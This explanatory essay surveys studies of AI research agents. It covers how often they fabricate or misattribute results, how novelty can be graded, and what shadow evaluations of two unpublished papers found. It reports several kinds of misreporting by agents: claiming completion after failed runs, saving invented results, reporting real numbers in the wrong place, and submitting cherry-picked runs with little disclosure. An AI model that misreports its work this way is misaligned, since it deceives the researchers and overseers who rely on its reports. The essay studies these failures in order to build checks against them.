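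Many of the agents that claimed completion may have been mistaken, because a run could fail over a single missing requirement. Su and colleagues identified the claims by their wording, which is not evidence that the agents invented data. A mistake is a less convincing explanation for the runs that scored below 50, of which 61.2 percent also claimed completion.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

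In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers failed on honesty. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined these failures in *Beyond fabrication* and found that the most common fault was that the paper did not match the actual work. A typical paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 211 reported results by hand. The files supported 158 of them. Another 47 values were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were not in the files at all. In one paper, the result reported for the new method came from the baseline. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place, and conclude that misattribution is the typical failure.

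The study's control weakens this conclusion. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers, 88 percent of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the agents' files, which contain a great many numbers. An invented number would therefore often match some entry by chance and count as misattributed. In one paper, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The baseline case shows that real misattribution happens, but the estimate of four in five may be too high.

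The count of 114 also depends on which model does the grading. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on honesty, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, so GPT-6 Astra's lead in the benchmark probably doesn't come only from grading its own papers.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counted as a problem | How common it was |
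|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*MLR-Bench*) | Results from synthetic or placeholder data | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results or settings that contradict the files | 5% to 77% of papers, depending on the agent |
| Su and colleagues | A claim of completion after a failed run | 75.5% of failed runs |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | A number without support from the right source | Roughly a quarter to a third of numbers |

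The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. Suppose each paper contains 100 numbers, and each number independently has a 1 percent chance of being false. A study that counts false numbers would find a rate of about 1 percent, while a study that counts papers with at least one false number would find about 63 percent. Some definitions are also broader than others. ResearchArena counts a training setting that differs from the text as a mismatch, but MLR-Bench would not have counted it as synthetic data.

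Mismatch rates in ResearchArena ranged from 5 to 77 percent across agents given the same topics and guidelines, so the agent clearly matters. The effects of the task and the instructions are harder to separate. *MLR-Bench* and ResearchArena required a complete paper on an open-ended topic, which gives agents many opportunities to fabricate, while *FrontierChallenge* supplied the data and specified the outputs. But open-ended tasks don't always lead to false reporting. In two shadow evaluations, agents received the questions of unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the answers. The agents' final papers contained no significant misreporting.

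### Invented citations

A citation is easier to check than a result, because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Invented citations are becoming more common in published research. Topaz and colleagues, cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), studied about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found a fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

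These rates are far below the 8 to 72 percent in ResearchArena, although Zhang and colleagues also counted real works with incorrect details. A person still has to confirm what automatic searches find. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Confirming that a reference exists also doesn't show whether the cited paper supports the claim.

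### Tracing each number to a log entry

Searching the files for a reported value is not enough to verify it. In the samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, a plain search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. They built a checker that also tests whether the value belongs to the result described in the paper:

1. The checker extracts each decimal number, percentage or number in scientific notation, along with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
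2. It collects the numbers in the result files and logs. It ignores the agent's code and prose, where the agent could have typed anything.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the label of each entry matches the words from the paper.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers. It certifies the original only if the match score is high enough and beats the score of every altered version.

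The match score is

score = shared / √(all × paper),

where "shared" is the number of words that appear in both places, "all" is the number that appear in either, and "paper" is the number taken from the paper. If the paper and the label each supply four words and have three in common, there are five different words in all, and the score is 3 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67. The minimum for certification is 0.12.

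In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labeled as that entropy, with a score of 0.38, and the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 hand-checked results, and 78 of those 85 (92 percent) were properly supported. But it misses about two thirds of supported numbers. In the final test, 57 percent of the numbers it did not certify were supported, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely but not evidence of fabrication. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 percent of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

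Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed most of the AI judge's honesty conditions, but the checker certified only 14 percent of their numbers, compared with 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra's. The judge had examined only two or three headline numbers per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the other numbers are less reliable, but they have not confirmed this with a separate sample.

Some of this checking would be unnecessary if a program, instead of the agent, inserted the numbers from the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would prevent most of the misattribution they found, though it would not make the experiment sounder.

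### Rerunning the code

The evaluator can rerun the submitted code on a clean machine, as in PaperBench and PaperBenchX. To check a paper's numbers, the evaluator deletes the saved results, reruns the code with the original random seeds and compares the output with the paper. This catches numbers that an agent typed into a results file without computing them.

Kimi Code's image paper would have been harder to catch. A rerun would produce similar results from the same prewritten values. The reported numbers could also be traced to saved files, because the program saved its invented results there. Someone has to read the code to notice that the results did not come from a working model. But a rerun would expose other parts of the paper, which describe analyses that had no code.

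Rerunning everything can cost as much as the original experiments. An evaluator can save time by choosing some at random. Suppose that three of a paper's 20 experiments never took place, and the evaluator reruns five (the numbers are invented). The chance of picking at least one of the three is

1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16) ≈ 0.60.

This deters the agent only if it can't predict which experiments the evaluator will choose, and if one false result has consequences for the whole paper.

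### Filing the plan first

An agent can write its hypothesis, planned experiments, number of seeds and measure of success before it sees any results. The system then stores this plan where the agent can't edit it. Afterwards, a checker compares the plan with the logs and the paper, and the agent has to explain any differences. The agents in ResearchArena wrote plans before their experiments, so the researchers could tell that some had left out a planned baseline or ablation.

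A plan also helps when every reported number is true but the selection is misleading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. If the plan had specified three runs per dataset, a checker could have counted the extra runs in the logs.

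The comparison has to start from the plan, not from a launch script like the one that misled Claude Fable 5 in *Into the Unknown*. The plan must also leave room for changes, because researchers often learn from early results that a planned experiment is pointless. Filing a plan doesn't help detect an invented number for a planned experiment.

### Accepting "no result"

Telling the agent not to fabricate did not work in *MLR-Bench*, possibly because the task still required a paper with results. A task specification can instead allow the agent to submit a report that explains what it tried, what failed and why the evidence is inconclusive.

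*AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a different system from Karpathy's, gives some support for this. Its system can continue, revise or stop an experiment depending on the evidence. The developers recorded five issues in its work, compared with 11 to 27 for other research systems. It also has its ideas reviewed before testing them, so it is unclear how much the option to stop contributed to the lower count. In ResearchArena, Codex often wrote up negative results and had the fewest mismatches, but we can't tell from a comparison of three agents whether one caused the other.

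If the outcome is also a training reward, an honest report of "no result" must score above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper with a positive finding scores 1 point and that an audit catches 60 percent of fabricated papers, which then score 0. After a failed experiment, fabrication would score 0.4 points on average, so an honest "no result" must score more than that. But raising its score reduces what an agent gains from trying again, and agents in *Into the Unknown* already tended to write up a shortfall instead of fixing it. The specification should therefore require any report of failure to include logs of a serious attempt.

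### Can AI systems find the errors?

Checking thousands of papers with these methods is too much work for people alone. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI systems can do it. Their project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each evaluating a policy's effects. They could not have experts review them all.

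One study first catalogued research errors in the CRED codebook, then measured what share of planted errors each AI verifier found. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months earlier, found around 30 percent. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a verifier running on GPT-5.6 Sol found 99 percent. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

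The 99 percent comes from papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, as a fabricated paper likely would. The researchers also planted only the types of error they thought to include, and agents may make other kinds. An isolated error may be easier to spot because it clashes with the rest of the paper, whereas if an agent invents an entire dataset, the text and tables can all agree.

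High recall is also of limited use if a verifier raises many false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess whether a verifier's findings were valid, but that verifier ran on GPT-5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it. They therefore have no false-alarm rate to go with GPT-5.6 Sol's 99 percent result. Even two false alarms per paper would leave people with 2,000 findings to investigate across the project's 1,000 papers. The verifiers' confidence scores are still too poorly calibrated to show which papers need no human review.

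## Can novelty be graded?

An accurate report of real experiments can still repeat what other researchers published years ago. Suppose an agent finds that a certain salt makes a battery electrolyte last longer, and a rerun confirms it. Someone who calls this result new could mean any of three things:

- It is new to the agent, which worked it out instead of recalling it from its training data.
- It is absent from the literature, because nobody has published it.
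- It is new in a way that matters, because it changes what other researchers believe or try next.

An agent that rediscovers a well-known additive may have reasoned well, but it has added nothing to chemistry. An untested salt isn't worth a paper either if nobody has tested it because it would obviously corrode the electrodes, even though it is absent from the literature.

Developers can check whether a result is new to the agent by choosing problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended, as METR tried to do with the NanoGPT speedrun. Outsiders find this harder because they rarely know exactly what a commercial model trained on.

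One earlier paper is enough to refute the claim that a result is absent from the literature, but no search can fully confirm that claim. Whether a result counts as novel also depends on how narrowly one describes it. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, note that an idea can count as novel for combining known elements in a new way or applying them in a new context. By that standard, almost any proposal is new if the description is detailed enough.

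Whether a new result matters is a judgement at first. Better evidence comes later, when other researchers build on the result or ignore it.

Many developers report no novelty check. Ding and colleagues found a novelty check in only 38 percent of the 24 working systems they examined. They treat the figure as a rough guide because their two raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about whether a system's code was available.

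### Distance from earlier work

Early automatic measures of novelty used citations. Schopf and Färber describe one from 2013 that looks for unusual combinations of cited work. A paper on electrolytes that cites research on insect wings would score high, even if the citation were only padding.

Newer measures compare the texts themselves. A language model turns each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A measure published by Yin and colleagues in 2023 takes the distance from a paper P to the closest earlier paper Q:

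novelty(P) = min d(P, Q), over all earlier papers Q.

If the three closest earlier papers are at distances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 (invented numbers), the novelty score is 0.20.

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found a way to test such measures without having anyone rate how novel a paper is. They change the collection of earlier papers and check whether the score moves in the right direction. For example, a paper should look less novel after they add a copy of it to the collection:

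s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C),

where s is the novelty score and C is the original collection. The minimum-distance measure passed this test almost every time, and also when the added paper was a paraphrase. It did much worse when Liu and Zhai took a quarter of a paper's claims and scattered them over several earlier papers. The score then fell for only 66 percent of papers, when chance alone would give about half.

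They also collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper lowered the score in only 25 percent of cases. In the rest, the score didn't change because another paper was already closer. In the invented example, a missing paper at a distance of 0.25 would leave the score at 0.20, even if it contained the same idea in different words. The paper the reviewer named was typically the eighth closest, so a measure using the 20 closest papers would include it in more than half of these cases.

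### Searching the literature

An AI judge can search for related papers, read them and decide whether they already contain the idea. The original AI Scientist had such a judge. In Liu and Zhai's tests, the judge's novelty score fell for 70 percent of papers when the search results included an exact copy, and the judge did no better than chance when the claims were scattered. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, a small model now several generations old.

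OpenNovelty, a more structured search, did better. It has to cite evidence for its conclusions about each of a paper's contributions. It identified every exact copy, at least 96 percent of paraphrases and about 77 percent of scattered claims, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. This test covered only 100 papers in two fields. The searches were also easier than real ones, since each collection held only one or two thousand papers, all on the right subject.

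People can miss earlier work too unless they look for it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts searched for existing work resembling each of 50 AI-written research documents, rather than rating the documents' novelty. They concluded that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. These documents didn't credit their sources, and plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

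The true share could be higher, because experts may miss some sources, or lower, because people told to look for similarities may count loose ones. The 24 percent figure does show that a proposal can look original to a reader who hasn't searched for its source. It doesn't show that AI systems borrow from earlier work more than people do, since human proposals borrow too.

### Expert ratings before and after the work

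*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the best-known comparison of human and AI ideas, relied on expert ratings. Forty-nine researchers in language processing each wrote a proposal, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 blind reviews.

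*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The agent generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, about 95 percent of them duplicates, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The human participants had ten days to write one idea each. The result therefore compares the agent's best ideas from a large batch with single attempts by humans.

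In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether it came from an AI or a human. They could change experimental details but not the core method, and spent about 100 hours on average. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the resulting papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

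| Average score out of 10 | Novelty, idea only | Novelty, finished project | Overall, idea only | Overall, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

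The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores seems odd at first, because the core methods hadn't changed and poor results don't make a method less original. The second group of reviewers can't just have been stricter in general, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. The reviewers may have understood the AI ideas better after seeing them implemented, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

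Separate evidence suggests that novelty ratings partly reflect overall quality. Liu and Zhai considered only papers on which reviewers agreed, and took the 100 with the highest and the 100 with the lowest novelty ratings from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For 93.5 percent of these papers, the technical novelty rating matched the conference's decision, meaning that a highly rated paper was accepted or a low-rated one was rejected.

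An AI judge called RAG-Novelty, which rates a paper after retrieving similar ones, matched these reviewers well (rank correlation 0.69). But the correlation hardly changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the judge's summary of related work with one written for a random other paper, so its ratings depended mostly on the title and abstract. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the ideas in both of Si's studies, is several generations old. The larger comparisons since then have used newer models, but experts rated ideas that nobody had carried out, so these comparisons can't show whether the drop after execution has shrunk.

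### How well AI judges agree with experts

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest of these comparisons. The team gave 26 AI systems the research question and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had them propose hypotheses. 6,749 scientists who had written the preprints then rated the hypotheses, returning 25,139 sets of ratings.

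Three AI judges used the same rating scale, but their ratings never had a correlation above 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement) with the scientists' ratings on any quality. Bao and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could tell which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. AI judges, text-distance measures and models trained on general human preferences all performed near chance.

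A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, judging novelty correctly 69 percent of the time in biology and 64 percent in social science. They also found that two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, which leaves little agreement for a model to reproduce. Because the model and the reviewers had different tasks, these figures don't show that the model judges novelty better than a person does.

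Scientists also rated AI hypotheses closer to their own as less novel, but they were more willing to adopt them. Their willingness depended more on a hypothesis's probability of being true than on its novelty. A system trained to propose whatever scientists would adopt might therefore learn to propose safe ideas.

Schopf and Färber built RINoBench from 1,381 ideas in ICLR submissions, which the conference's reviewers had rated for novelty. An AI judge receives an idea and its related work, and scores the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The best model, GPT-5, had an F1 of 17.2 out of 100, averaged with equal weight for each of the five scores. Choosing scores at random would give about 18.5.

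The models did so badly because they almost always answered 3 or 4. None of the seven correctly identified a single idea as not novel. Their scores were usually close to the reviewers', but a judge that gave every idea a 3 would also have been close. It would have been off by 0.86 points on average, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5.

Newer models have not done better on this benchmark. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six in *Think-Probe-Respond*, including GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 17.1. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the novelty score from a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. This worked best with a Gemma model, which reached 25.2. The improvement suggests that the models' internal states contained information about novelty that was not reflected in their answers, but 25.2 is still a low score.

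The written explanations were much better than the scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90 percent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 percent of their points about what was new. An AI judge may therefore be useful for listing what a person should consider, even if its score is not useful. The reviewers' ratings are not a pure measure of novelty, since they come from the same kind of ICLR data in which Liu and Zhai found novelty and quality closely linked.

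Other 2026 comparisons also found disagreement:

- *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 expert comparisons between pairs of AI ideas. All 14 models tested as judges differed persistently from the experts, most of all on feasibility.
- In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated research questions written by AI models as highly novel. Experts preferred the questions from real papers, which they found broader and less obvious.
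- In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert reviewed 30 pairs, each with an AI-generated idea and one already validated as novel. The expert chose the validated idea every time, including in 25 pairs that an AI judge had got wrong. The researchers selected those 25 because of the errors, so they don't show how often the judge fails.

Giving the AI judges more specific criteria may help. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* found that the AI judges' ratings of how narrow each question was agreed strongly with the experts' views on which questions were obvious.

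### Hiding everything after a date

An evaluator can grade novelty without relying on opinions by choosing a past date, giving the agent only the literature published before it, and comparing the agent's ideas with papers published afterwards. An idea that matches a later paper was probably worth pursuing, because other researchers pursued it.

*HindSight* (2026) used this method and found that ideas an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers (correlation −0.29). It concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because truly unusual ideas are less likely to match, at least for a few years. The test is easiest to pass with ideas that many research groups are about to have, so it measures foresight about a field better than it measures originality.

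Training data can also contaminate the test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checks whether models anticipate papers from 2026, but four of its six models came out that year and may have trained on some of those papers. Excluding these four would have left only outdated models, so *IdeaTaste* keeps them and compares them with the two older ones. It also has experts review proposals that match no human paper, to separate weak ideas from good ones that nobody has tried yet. Experts therefore still have to judge whether a new idea matters.

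### Peer review as a grader

Peer reviewers judge a whole paper, including whether its contribution is new enough to publish. Conferences provide this review for free, so it is an attractive test for developers of research agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known cases. The AI Scientist's successor produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. Zochi, a system from Intology, produced a paper that ACL 2025 accepted for its main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the reviewers.

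An acceptance is hard to interpret without the number of failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many generated papers, announce the successes and never disclose the rest. Suppose that each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance (an invented figure). A developer that submits 20 has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

of getting at least one accepted. The workshop result is more informative in this respect, because readers know that one of three submissions succeeded, though three is a very small sample.

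Acceptance also depends heavily on who reviews the paper. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Both figures can be true because the committees rejected most papers. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and only 12 of those are the same, each accepts 12 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 24.

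Kirgis and colleagues instead used shadow evaluations, in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers reviewed agents' versions of them. The reviewers gave these versions 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, but only 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and clearly rejected both. They knew the subject far better than most conference reviewers would, but they also knew that an AI system had written the versions, and they may have favored their own approach.

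### AI reviewers

AI systems increasingly review papers too. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and considered unusually good by editors and authors. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct.

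Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

A helpful review can still reach a different verdict from a human reviewer's. Si and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, with one accepted and one rejected submission in each pair. It picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is fairly good given how often human committees disagree, but it concerns overall merit rather than novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviews focus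 too much on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty compared with expert reviews.

Reviewers who see only the manuscript can also miss fabricated results, as in ResearchArena. An agent can revise a paper to please one AI reviewer without impressing another, as ScientistTwo did.

### A society of 936 agents

In November 2026, researchers at alphaXiv, MIT and other institutions released *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of what agents produce when they review and build on each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models, and shared their code and data.

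The agents checked results well when they ran the code. In their audits, they recalculated main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. They did less well when they reviewed from the text alone. At a journal the agents founded, text-only reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly described the limitation.

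A guest editor at the journal turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Running the programs therefore showed which criticisms mattered, while the reviewers' "major" and "minor" labels were only a rough guide.

In one comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and matched human preprints from the same months, with the authors' names removed. On a 10-point scale, the agent papers scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and the method is weak. In a separate test, all 21 versions of text-only AI judges failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words.

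The second comparison was between the contributions of 125 agent studies on continual learning, which is how a model can learn new things without losing old ones, and those of 166 human papers on the subject from leading conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers contributed something new to the field, such as a method, a benchmark or an observed phenomenon, but only 20 percent of the agent studies did. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built themselves.

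This is a more concrete standard than a novelty score, because a reader can identify the new method or benchmark and look for it in earlier work. But the comparison favors the human papers, because only they had already passed a selection process that rewards new contributions. The agents' community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6 percent of all its studies reported support for their main hypothesis. That policy encourages honest reporting, but it may also have led agents to stop at a careful diagnosis. A fairer test would compare the agents with human researchers working under the same rules, or count only the agent papers that a leading conference would accept.

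## Does splitting research into checkable parts lose what matters in discovery?

The agents that studied continual learning checked their results carefully, but in most of their studies they diagnosed small problems in test setups they had built themselves. Stricter checks on each step would not have led them to a bigger question. Someone has to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when a project should start over. These decisions affect every later task, but none of them has its own score. Writers on science disagreed about how much such decisions matter long before research agents existed.

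### What a specification may leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave one reason for concern in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and thought scientists rely on it when they choose problems. A scientist who picks a good problem senses that there is something to find before she can describe it, so she may be unable to explain her choice to a colleague, let alone write it into a rubric.

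In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi compared dividing up research to a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes an equal share of the pieces home, they will make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do much better around one table, where everyone can see each new piece go in and look for the next one. They still divide the work, but they decide who does what as the picture emerges. A pipeline with fixed stages is closer to the first arrangement, because it divides the work in advance.

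In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a field usually agree on which problems matter and what counts as a solution, but that a revolution changes those standards along with the theory. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble each other by saying that they all contain a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier explained why metals gain weight when they burn, but he gave up the old explanation of their resemblance. If a leading chemist had written a rubric in 1770, Lavoisier would probably have lost marks for leaving that resemblance unexplained.

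Numerical scores can have the same weakness. In a later essay, Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's sun-centered system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A hill-climbing loop that kept only changes improving the predictions would have discarded Copernicus's system.

### A maze where the score misleads

Computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a fixed objective can prevent people from reaching an ambitious goal, because the steps toward that goal often look nothing like it. The first large electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephone equipment. A funder who judged research by its resemblance to a computer would probably have rejected work on vacuum tubes.

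Part of their evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which they tested simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary program repeatedly copied and altered the better networks. In one version, "better" meant finishing closer to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the program ignored the exit and favored robots that finished somewhere new. It scored each robot as

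novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₅) / 15,

where the d's are the distances from the robot's final position to the 15 nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations.

In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and the closeness score both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for the closeness score. In a harder maze, where robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the closeness score in 3, and selecting robots at random in 4.

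A program could easily check whether a robot had reached the exit. The problem came from using distance to the exit to guide the robot. A task specification can set a strict test for the finished work and let the agent decide how to produce it.

Lehman and Stanley designed the harder maze to mislead, so their experiment shows that a fixed score can block a search, but not how often this happens in science. Novelty search also depends on a score, and that score can fail too. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Research has far more possible directions than a maze, so rewarding agents for novelty alone would probably produce mostly useless results.

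### The case for splitting research anyway

Kuhn's account also supports the opposing view. He thought most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within accepted standards. He argued that this narrow work eventually exposes a faulty theory, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect will notice that a measurement doesn't fit. Agents that are good at narrow tasks could therefore contribute to a scientific revolution that nobody had set as a goal.

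Tacit knowledge is also less of an obstacle than it was in Polanyi's day. Language models learn from examples, so an expert who can't explain how she recognizes a good idea can still teach a model by labeling many good and bad ones. The small model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings learned to judge novelty with some success. Simon also argued, using the example of an architect, that people solve ill-structured problems by working through well-structured parts, and can change how they divide the problem as they go.

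Mathematics provides the best evidence that important discoveries can come from checkable tasks. The AI-written proofs of late 2026 settled questions that had occupied mathematicians for decades, and the proof checker only had to verify that each proof was correct. People had chosen the questions, but the split between posing problems and solving them is much older than AI, and any number of solvers can work on one good question. According to MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a proposal from the University of Michigan and its partners for a public list of open scientific problems, a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had 1,217 entries in July 2026, 555 of them solved. One automated effort had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

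In other fields, the gains have been more modest. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents and ScientistTwo both beat human results, but people had already found each problem and a way to measure progress on it.

### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

In their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two papers under submission to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Each paper's authors had spent months on these questions and then reviewed the agents' answers. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't find the authors' answers online.

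One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work before anyone knew the correct answers for those data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

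Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the internet. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
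|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas.

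The logs pointed to five reasons for the poor results:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, and drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or find a new idea.
- They never started over. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and, with over 100 hours left, never tried a fundamentally different one. It argued instead that no such alarm could exist.
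- They managed their resources badly. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Better agent software might fix the poor budgeting and the forgotten instructions. The other failures involved decisions that were not scored, such as how much evidence is enough and when to abandon an approach.

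The agents had some outside help with those decisions. Their AI self-reviewer read successive drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

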